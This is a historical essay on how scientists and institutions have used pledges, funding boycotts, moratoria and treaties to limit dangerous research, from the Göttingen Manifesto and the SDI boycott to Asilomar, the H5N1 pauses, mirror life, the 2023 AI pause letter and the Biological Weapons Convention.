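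The eighteen appear to have kept their pledge, though this was easy because the government never asked them to take part in weapons work. They went on promoting nuclear power, as they had said they would, and several helped to found the Federation of German Scientists in 1959.

Their advice to the country had less effect. In May 1957 the government accepted an American plan to give NATO allies weapons that could deliver nuclear warheads, while the warheads stayed under American control. By 1963 the West German army had short-range missiles that could carry only nuclear warheads. When a member of the British Parliament asked in 1970 whether such arrangements broke the 1954 promise, a minister replied that West Germany had renounced only manufacture (Hansard).

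That promise had another gap, since it covered manufacture only on West German soil. Otto Haxel, one of the eighteen, suspected that Strauß was planning to build bombs jointly with France, and he was nearly right. From late 1957 Strauß negotiated secretly with France and Italy to produce nuclear weapons together, until Charles de Gaulle ended the talks in 1958. The physicists had refused to take part in any way, which covered work abroad. This is the best argument that their pledge added something to the treaty, though French scientists could have done much of the work without them.

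Historians mostly explain West Germany's non-nuclear status by its alliance with the United States. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) argues that the country pursued the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and that Washington may have had to threaten to abandon West Germany militarily to make it stop. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the evidence convincing but thinks American reassurance mattered too. When the United States dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, Bonn became interested in its own weapons again. But according to a summary published by the Dutch research institute HCSS, Alexander Lanoszka thinks coercion mattered less than people assume and that economic or technological dependence was a better source of leverage.

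West Germany then gave up the nuclear option in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and Germany did so again in the treaty that settled its reunification. The German Historical Institute calls this second renunciation probably the most important condition for international acceptance of a united Germany. The physicists' contribution looks small by comparison. It mainly made a German bomb harder to propose at home. The University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”* links their declaration to the mass campaign against nuclear arms that spread across the country in 1958.

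Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, concludes that moral responsibility was only one of the signers' many motives, which also included calculations about science policy, and that all eighteen gained in prominence. Mixed motives don't make a pledge less binding, and they may make it easier to keep, since a physicist whose reputation rests on having refused would lose it by joining weapons work.

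### The boycott of Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defensive shield that would make nuclear missiles “impotent and obsolete”. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Its basic research office began recruiting academics in spring 1985 and advertised their enthusiastic response. Physicists who thought the shield was a fantasy saw that officials were treating grant applications as evidence of support for the programme. David Mermin of Cornell told Physics Today that anyone who applied was endorsing the programme, whatever disclaimer they attached.

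Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started separate petitions against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and later merged them. The signers called SDI “ill conceived and dangerous” and promised “neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds”, according to the American Physical Society. This red line was well made because SDI funds came from one programme, so it was clear whether a scientist had taken them. It was also narrow, because a signer could still accept money for laser research from another branch of the Pentagon.

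By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them (The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand*, 1985). At Princeton 75% of the physicists signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. In May 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. According to a September 1986 report reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*, 57% of professors in the top 20 physics departments had signed.

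The campaign was weaker outside physics faculties. Between a fifth and a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineering faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts (Physics Today). J. R. Shealy, an engineer in the department, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. Charles writes in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that, for Shealy, SDI wasn't about shooting down missiles. Employees at government and industrial laboratories had little say over where their funding came from, so taking the pledge might have meant resigning. Critics there instead wrote a petition asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

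The refusal also went further than most physicists wanted. In a telephone survey of 549 physicists, commissioned by an organisation opposed to SDI, 62% opposed deploying a system and 23% supported it. But 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it, which the signers were refusing to do.

By August 1985 academics had sent the SDI office close to 2,000 applications, *‘Star wars’ stirs debate at colleges* reported in The Christian Science Monitor. An official said his office didn't get excited about “two or three universities that don't like what we're doing”. He had little reason to worry, because the office had awarded only 94 research contracts from its 1985 budget, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. If nine out of ten applicants had withdrawn, about 200 would have been left, although some of the best would have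 been missing.

Universities received a small share of SDI contract money. GAO counted $18.6 million for educational institutions in 1985, or 1.9% of the money it could classify. Academic funding then grew quickly despite the boycott. *Science and the Military*, an early 1988 special issue of the radical magazine *Science for the People*, included an article on how scientists were stopping SDI, but it also reported that this funding rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, after adjusting for inflation.

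John Kogut, who helped start the Illinois petition, had a more modest aim. In *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*, he told The Christian Science Monitor that slowing the programme would give Congress time to reconsider. Congress gave SDI about $2.8 billion for 1986 instead of the $3.7 billion Reagan requested, but that was still twice the previous year's budget. The Clinton administration closed the programme in 1993, with no shield built. The boycott may have helped by denying SDI the approval of prominent physicists, but the programme's cost, its technical problems and the end of the Cold War were probably more important.

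Defenders of SDI pointed to Soviet work on missile defence. Most physicists saw the rivalry as a reason against SDI, since 83% of those surveyed agreed that the Soviets could develop effective countermeasures to any system that worked. Officials called the signers a small minority, and Jack Ruina of MIT, who had deep doubts about SDI himself, objected in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* to pressure on colleagues. Neither complaint was about signers secretly taking SDI money, and they seem to have kept their promise.

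### The biologists' pledge

In the mid-1980s the Committee for Responsible Genetics, an American campaign group, circulated a similar pledge among biologists and chemists. Hundreds promised not to engage “knowingly” in research or teaching that would further the development of chemical and biological warfare agents.

This pledge was much harder to check than the boycott of SDI. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, and the army described its growing biological research programme as purely defensive. A biologist who took army money to work on an anthrax vaccine could honestly believe he was keeping the pledge, while a colleague could object that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to use anthrax as a weapon. The signers had defined the work they would refuse by its purpose, and in biology the same experiment can serve several purposes. They could have defined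 it by its funder, as the physicists did, but that would have ruled out vaccine research that many of them supported.

### The Science Council of Japan

Some institutions make pledges on behalf of researchers who did not sign them. The Science Council of Japan has 210 members and represents about 840,000 researchers, according to The Japan Times (2017). In 1950 it declared that scientists would never again take part in research for war. It repeated the promise in 1967, after news that the US military had helped pay for a Physical Society of Japan conference.

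The pressure returned in 2015, when the defence ministry set up a fund for basic research with possible military uses. The ministry tried to meet the usual objections in advance. *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) lists the fund's terms: the ministry would not limit publication, give researchers secret information, classify their results or let programme officers interfere.

The council responded in March 2017 with a third statement, the *Statement on Research for Military Security* (Science Council of Japan, 2017), which recalled the remorse behind the first two. The council's later summary (Science Council of Japan, 2018) says that military research is in tension with academic freedom and that the council “inherits” the earlier statements. Inheriting them was softer than making a new vow. The French Foreign Ministry's *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires*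 described the 2017 statement as a call for caution, which seems right. The conservative journalist Yoshiko Sakurai presented it in 2020 as another absolute refusal, and complained that a body inside the state was rejecting the state's own defence research.

The council could not forbid anyone to apply, but it influenced universities. They sent the fund 58 applications in 2015 and about a dozen in 2018, even though the fund's budget had grown enormously. Hokkaido University gave up a grant it already held. The effect then wore off. In 2022 the council's president wrote to the government that researchers could no longer simply separate work with military potential from other work, and in 2025 universities sent in more than 100 applications. Worries about China and North Korea probably contributed, and so did tight university budgets.

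Meanwhile, in 2020, Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the scholars the council had nominated as members, without giving reasons. Under a law passed in June 2025, the council will become a corporation separate from the government in October 2026. Supporters say this will make it more independent, because the prime minister will no longer appoint its members. Critics point out that the prime minister will appoint its auditors and the people who evaluate it. The law did not cancel the council's three statements, but by 2025 they were no longer keeping many universities away from the money.

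### German civil clauses

About 70 German universities and colleges have a civil clause, a rule that commits them to research for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986. The wording varies widely, and some clauses are more an aspiration than a ban.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, German politicians argued that universities should not refuse to help while the country was trying to rebuild its army. In 2024 the federal research ministry questioned whether civil clauses were still appropriate. That summer Bavaria banned them. Its law also requires universities to work with the armed forces when the state government decides that this is necessary for national security. No Bavarian university was known to have a civil clause, so the ban mainly prevents future ones. Trade unionists, academics and peace groups challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional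 court in 2025.

A university is easier to control in this way than the eighteen physicists were. A state can regulate by law what a public institution puts in its rules, but the constitution protects individual researchers' freedom. A professor who doesn't want to design weapons is also unlikely to do it well if ordered to.

### Autonomous weapons and armed robots

AI researchers first issued appeals and only later made pledges. News reports often conflate these documents, but only the last two commit their signers to anything.

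| Year | Document | What the signers asked for or promised | Signers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open letter from AI and robotics researchers | Asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind |
| 2017 | Open letter from heads of technology companies | Asked the United Nations to act against autonomous weapons | Elon Musk |
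| 2018 | Future of Life Institute pledge | Promised not to take part in or support making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons | DeepMind, Elon Musk |
| 2022 | Robot makers' open letter | Promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to | Boston Dynamics, Unitree |

In the 2018 pledge, a lethal autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks people without a human decision. The signers agreed that nobody should let a machine make the decision to take a life.

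DeepMind signed as an organisation, but it was already a subsidiary of Google, which did not sign. When Google dropped its wider promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, Hassabis was one of the two executives who announced the change. The change did not contradict the 2018 pledge, since a company can work on many kinds of weapon without letting a machine decide whom to kill. DeepMind doesn't appear to have withdrawn its signature, but whether the signature still restrains anyone depends on Google's decisions.

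Musk's case is harder to defend. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported in February, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI had entered a secret contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters (2026). Entrants must write software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for many drones at once. According to The Decoder, the later phases include finding targets and ultimately attacking them. Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, contrasts this with the statements Musk signed in 2017 and 2018 and concludes that he now wants to develop the killer drones he used to oppose.

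Entering the contest doesn't by itself prove that Musk broke the pledge. The pledge rules out a swarm that a commander can tell to attack whatever it finds in an area, because the drones would then make the decision to kill. If he has to approve each target, a person still makes that decision. Reports of the contest don't make clear which kind of system SpaceX and xAI proposed. But the signers also promised not to "support" the development of such weapons, and software for controlling armed swarms comes close to that even if the first version keeps a person in charge. Musk signed as an individual and his companies did not sign, but that is a weak excuse because he controls them.

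Other AI companies were interested in the same contest. Two of the chosen contractors were to use OpenAI's technology, only for translating voice commands, according to Fintool, and Google entered but later withdrew. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over its own red lines. A signer who stayed out could therefore expect a competitor to take the work. A signer could also expect to get away with entering, because the contest was secret, outsiders learned of the entries through leaks, and the pledge has no inspectors or penalties.

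In a letter of October 2022, six companies promised not to arm their walking and general-purpose robots, which anyone could buy, and to review customers' intended uses “when possible”. They said they did not object to the technologies governments already used to defend themselves. Ghost Robotics, an American company whose four-legged robot had appeared with a rifle on its back a year earlier, did not sign.

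Unitree, the only Chinese signer, sells robot dogs cheaply and in large numbers. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model. The company has said that it does not sell to the Chinese military, which may be true, since an army can buy the robots through a dealer and fit the guns itself. Unitree's promise to review customers does little to stop a buyer who lies or buys second-hand. To keep such buyers from arming its robots, Unitree would have to sell far fewer of them or make them hard to arm, and it promised to do neither.

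## Moratoria on risky experiments

More scientists are willing to agree to a moratorium than to a pledge, because a pledge usually means giving up a kind of work for good, while a moratorium only means postponing it until someone finds out how dangerous it is. Biologists paused some DNA experiments in 1974 and some influenza experiments in 2012, and nobody is known to have broken either pause. In 2023 an open letter called for a similar pause by AI companies, but none agreed.

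### What makes a moratorium work

A moratorium needs to list the experiments it covers clearly enough that researchers can tell whether theirs are included. A short list helps, since people accept a pause more readily if most of their work can continue. As with agreements not to publish, it also helps if few laboratories can do the experiments.

Funders and journals can enforce a pause that some researchers would otherwise ignore. A biologist who loses a grant usually has to stop, and one who can't publish gets no credit for going ahead. Neither threat has much effect on a company with its own money or on a military laboratory that doesn't intend to publish.

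Participants also need to know how the pause will end. They lose patience if nobody has said, and if it ends on a fixed date, they can wait it out without learning anything about the danger. A better plan states what would justify resuming and puts someone in charge of finding out whether those conditions have been met.

### The Berg letter

Paul Berg, whose committee called the 1974 moratorium, had already stopped an experiment of his own. In 1972 his laboratory at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object that the virus's genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), Berg was annoyed, but he talked to colleagues and put the work on hold. Within a year or so the technique had become so simple that, he later said, it could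 have been a high-school science experiment.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. Grace reports that the committee kept the list short partly to make it acceptable.

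The letter admitted that the concern rested on “judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk”. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who stopped work could expect a decision within months.

The eleven signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the easy method of combining DNA and had the most to gain by using it. Their participation was an advantage Szilard lacked in 1939, when the leading French team was outside his group.

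Many scientists protested the letter, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium. No one inspected laboratories, and Grace's source for the same claim is Berg's own later account. The claim is still believable, because the pause lasted only about seven months and a biologist who broke it could not have published the results without admitting it.

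### Asilomar and the funding rules

About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now opposed any restriction. On the last night, a law professor explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody. One participant told Michigan Public (2025) that lawyers also warned “there would be others who would step in” if the scientists didn't take the lead. The warnings frightened the audience, and the next day they overwhelmingly supported the organisers' recommendations. Cohen, who voted against, remembered seeing only two other hands raised and said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak.

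*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The conference kept the moratorium only for the experiments that caused the most concern, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

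In June 1976 NIH turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines, which set four levels of laboratory security and three levels of safety for the bacteria. At the middle level of bacterial safety, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. NIH funded the great majority of the research and could withdraw the money. In 1980 an American researcher conducted the first gene-transfer experiments on humans, in Italy and Israel, and NIH later barred him from its funding, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014).

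Sources disagree about why companies complied. Grace credits social pressure and says companies followed the rules more strictly than most universities. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to comply. Competition caused at least one lapse at a university. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and started again.

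Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979, but none became law. The NIH guidelines were easier to revise than a statute would have been. In January 1979 NIH relaxed the rules for *E. coli*, after experiments had caused no harm, and it relaxed them much further in the early 1980s. The episode probably delayed the field by two or three years at most.

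The organisers kept weapons off the agenda, as David Baltimore announced at the opening session. Berg later told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, suggests another reason: the new Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with the problem. He adds that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme, which drew on the same genetics. Asilomar's rules could bind scientists who depended on grants and publications, but not a government working in secret.

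### The bird flu experiments

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Their versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which genetic changes to watch for in nature. Critics feared that there would be an accident or that someone would copy the work.

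That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence, the board reversed itself, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. One difficulty with withholding the details was that officials had found no workable way to share them only with people who needed them, which Breit's committee had managed to do with fission papers in 1940. Both papers had come out in full by the end of June.

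In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this kind of work. They extended it and kept to it for a year. The field was small, its leaders had signed, and they had reason to fear that governments would impose stricter limits. When they ended the pause in January 2013, they said that scientists in the United States, or with American funding, should wait until the US government had set its conditions, which it did within weeks.

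The White House imposed the next pause in October 2014, after several US government laboratories had mishandled dangerous germs that year. It halted funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible. The pause initially covered 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. Officials had defined the work by its expected result, which is harder to judge in advance than the procedures listed in Berg's letter. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it.

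In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend “dangerous gain-of-function research”, meaning experiments that give a pathogen harmful new properties. A much stricter policy followed in July 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, it covers all pathogens and bans federal funding for seven kinds of research. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for five years. The 40 projects that agencies halted in 2025 remain suspended, although about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

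Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of such work, said the policy could be both too lax and too strict. Its vague wording leaves researchers unsure whether an experiment is allowed, so cautious ones may give up harmless work. The policy also doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, which the administration could regulate only with a new law.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

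In 2015 an international summit on human gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. The organisers avoided the word “moratorium”, and no one had the job of deciding when the conditions were met. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not warned the public.

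Scientists, including those in China, condemned him almost unanimously. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a global moratorium with a fixed initial term, after which countries could decide for themselves.

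He Jiankui's defection did not lead others to defect openly. Joliot-Curie's 1939 paper made the other physicists' silence pointless, but a laboratory that refuses to edit embryos loses little when another does, especially if the defector goes to prison. One defector would matter far more if the experiment could create an organism that spreads by itself.

### Mirror life

Biologists now face that possibility with mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune defences, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly work by recognising the usual forms, so they might fail against it. No one has made a mirror bacterium, and Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it is perhaps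 10 to 30 years away.

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. In an accompanying 299-page report, they asked researchers to pause the work and funders not to support it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025). Some of the scientists had been trying to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota stopped her project and explained, “We're saying, ‘We're not going to do it’” (ZME Science). The US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million as recently as 2019 to a group that aimed to build such cells.

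*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that over the following year, scientists discussed the danger at meetings in several countries, and some attendees of a fiftieth-anniversary gathering at Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed it to be safe. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but by February 2026 the major scientific bodies had not declared one. The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so a pause may already exist in practice.

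The dispute is about how far to extend the list. Mirror versions of single molecules can't reproduce, and they could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help manufacturers produce such molecules, but it would also be a step towards a living mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would start by banning research aimed directly at mirror life and leave these harder cases for later. This resembles Berg's approach in 1974, and it would probably get wide support.

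China's state natural science foundation has funded work on mirror versions of the machinery that copies and reads genes. Ting Zhu of Westlake University, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, argues in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research is premature. He has an obvious interest in the outcome, but he is defending research on mirror molecules, and the 2024 warning was about mirror organisms.

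The US policy of July 2026 bans seven kinds of research, including mirror life. The ban applies to anyone who wants federal money, but according to 虎嗅网, no government had yet passed a law against mirror life research. The same policy bars federal funding for researchers in China, so the US government can't use grants to influence them as NIH once influenced American laboratories.

The argument about rivals has hardly come up so far, perhaps because a mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as much as its enemies. It might come up later. Researchers at RAND Europe presented experts with scenarios, including one in which political tension led a state to develop a new biological weapon. Many of the experts who had trusted scientists to regulate themselves then decided that existing controls were not enough.

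### The letter asking for an AI pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

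Only a few companies could train such a system, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their leaders didn't sign, so most signers were asking other people to stop. Musk was a partial exception, since he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month. It released its first model in November. AI Impacts noted that Google announced its “largest and most capable” model yet in December.

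Outside funders and journals could not force a pause, although the small number of companies should have made one easier. The companies paid for their own research and earned money from products whether or not a journal published their methods. Any company that stopped alone risked losing customers and staff to the others. It was also unclear which models the letter covered, because developers can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, and OpenAI had kept the size of GPT-4 secret. The signers wanted the companies to use the six months to write shared safety rules, but did not say what would happen if the companies failed to do so.

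Some opponents also argued that rivals would gain from a pause. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said it would simply benefit China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company remained free to change its plans. In September Anthropic published a scaling policy with its own conditions for pausing.

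### Moratoria and rival states

The biological moratoria held partly because scientists gave up little by observing them. In 1974 nobody told Berg's committee that a seven-month pause at Stanford would help an enemy win a war. The flu researchers defended their work as preparation for a natural pandemic, and no government promoted He Jiankui's work as a national achievement. Of these appeals, only the AI letter had to overcome a serious claim that a foreign rival would benefit.

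A moratorium can fail even when governments have little interest in the experiment. AI Impacts describes a dispute among astronomers over sending messages to possible extraterrestrials, which some want to postpone until after an international discussion. No state badly wants to send such messages, yet a committee's 2007 draft rules were never adopted, and enthusiasts sent another message in 2017. They had no common funder, and the critics could not get the rest of the field to agree. Berg's committee had the advantage of a common funder and the field's agreement, so the way it organised the moratorium probably mattered too.

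Governments have occasionally paused work they wanted very much. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, far longer than Berg's, and it helped that each side could detect most of the other's tests. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet government later gave this as one of its reasons for resuming tests. The Soviet Union announced its decision at the end of August 1961 and tested a bomb on 1 September, so it must have been preparing while the moratorium was in force.

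## Red lines written into law and treaty: biological weapons

Biological weapons are much easier to hide than nuclear tests, because a factory that makes them can look like a vaccine plant. Even so, the United States gave them up in 1969, after scientists urged it to, and in 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty banning them. The United States largely complied, while the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

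### The Geneva Protocol and the wartime programmes

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of bacteriological weapons, so governments could still develop and stockpile them. Many also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which made the ban, for them, a promise not to use the weapons first. Japan and the United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

Ishii Shirō, the army doctor who became Japan's chief advocate of germ warfare, reportedly reasoned that diplomats would not have banned the weapon unless it was worth having. The story comes from later accounts, and Ishii had other arguments, including Japan's shortage of raw materials for ordinary weapons. If it is true, the ban drew his attention to a weapon, much as missing physics papers later drew Flerov's. Ishii's Unit 731, in occupied Manchuria, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments, by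 a common estimate, and Japanese forces spread disease in Chinese cities. After the war, American officials shielded Ishii from prosecution in return for his data.

Britain began its own programme in 1940 and tested anthrax on sheep on Gruinard, a Scottish island that stayed off limits until 1990. In the United States a committee of biologists advised the government to prepare, and in 1943 the army opened a research centre at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Maryland. Both countries feared a German programme, but they had again overestimated Germany, where Hitler had forbidden offensive work.

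Few of the biologists refused the work. Ira Baldwin, Detrick's first scientific director, decided that killing people was the immoral part of war and that the method of killing made little difference. Theodor Rosebury, a bacteriologist at Detrick, left after the war and in 1949 published a book warning the public about the weapons.

### The microbiologists' quarrel

In 1955 the society now called the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to advise the army's biologists at Detrick. The Vietnam War, in which American forces used tear gas and herbicides, made the committee controversial. Opponents said it lent the society's name to a perversion of medicine. Defenders thought that advising the government was an ordinary public service and that a scientific society should stay out of politics. In 1968, when Salvador Luria, a critic of the war, was the society's president, its council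 ended the committee despite protests from members.

Detrick had its own staff and could hire consultants, so it lost little practical help. But it lost the approval of the profession it recruited from, as the Pentagon later did when scientists boycotted missile defence money. The microbiologists had not promised to refuse weapons work, however, and any member could still advise the army privately.

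In 1967 about 5,000 other scientists, including 17 Nobel laureates, asked President Johnson to review American policy on chemical and biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, was one of the organisers. Johnson's government did not change the policy, but Meselson soon had a better way to influence it.

### Why the United States could renounce

Meselson had spent the summer of 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Detrick. By his account, an officer told him that biological weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason for the United States to want nobody to have them. In 1969 his Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser, and Meselson sent him papers making that case.

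The case against biological weapons began with their limited use to an army. Infections take days to develop, and their effect depends on the weather and on the health of the people exposed, so a commander could not plan a battle around them. They might also spread to his own side. Yet American field trials in the 1960s suggested that an attack could kill very large numbers of people, which made the weapons more of a threat to cities than to troops.

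The United States already had nuclear weapons for threatening cities, so it did not need biological weapons to retaliate against a germ attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, “If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em.” The United States therefore lost little by giving up biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did.

Keeping biological weapons had a disadvantage for the United States because they were cheap. Few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, but many could afford a biological one. They would learn from American research that the weapons worked and how to make them, which would erode the advantage the United States got from its wealth. A government without nuclear weapons might have concluded that it should keep its biological ones.

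The programme had also become a political burden. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Members of Congress began asking about both chemical and biological weapons, and in 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of retaliating in kind. Laird and the president's science advisers disagreed.

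On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited research to defence and ordered plans to destroy the stocks. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and the army had destroyed its stockpile by 1973. But the United States kept its chemical weapons and went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

Oppenheimer's committee failed to persuade Truman with the same argument about retaliation in 1949. Nixon accepted it twenty years later, but for a weapon that generals found much less useful than a hydrogen bomb. By appealing to American interests, the scientists probably influenced when he acted and how far he went. There is little sign that he would have given up a weapon the army valued because 5,000 scientists objected to it.

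### The Convention of 1972

Britain began proposing in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in 1975.

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because the ban is defined by purpose, it applies to new microbes and techniques too, and governments can't evade it by changing the container, as they could with the Hague declaration on gas. But, as with the biologists' pledge of the 1980s, outsiders can't easily tell what work on germs or toxins is for.

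The Convention has no inspectors or anyone else responsible for detecting violations. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American and British officials accepted this because they thought cheating would bring little military advantage. In White House recordings from the week of the signing, Nixon dismissed the treaty as meaningless.

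### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Yury Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who became vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the country's leaders to expand this work greatly. According to scientists who later described the programme, he told party and military officials in the early 1970s that molecular biology could produce new kinds of weapon and that the country was falling behind. The Soviet Union was behind in the science because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, had suppressed genetics for years, and military money was a way to rebuild the field.

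Within about two years of signing the Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines, some of which it did make. According to former staff, the public was told that it did civilian microbiology, employees with some clearance were told that they were working on defence against a germ attack, and a smaller group knew that it was developing biological weapons. Since the Convention permits defensive research, a scientist who noticed something odd could explain it as defensive work. Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, who became the organisation's deputy head, said it employed about 30,000 people.

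In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city and said so publicly in 1980, but they couldn't prove it. Meselson investigated for years and long found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he got permission to take a team to the city. They mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. The question had taken thirteen years to settle, though inspectors with access might have answered it in weeks.

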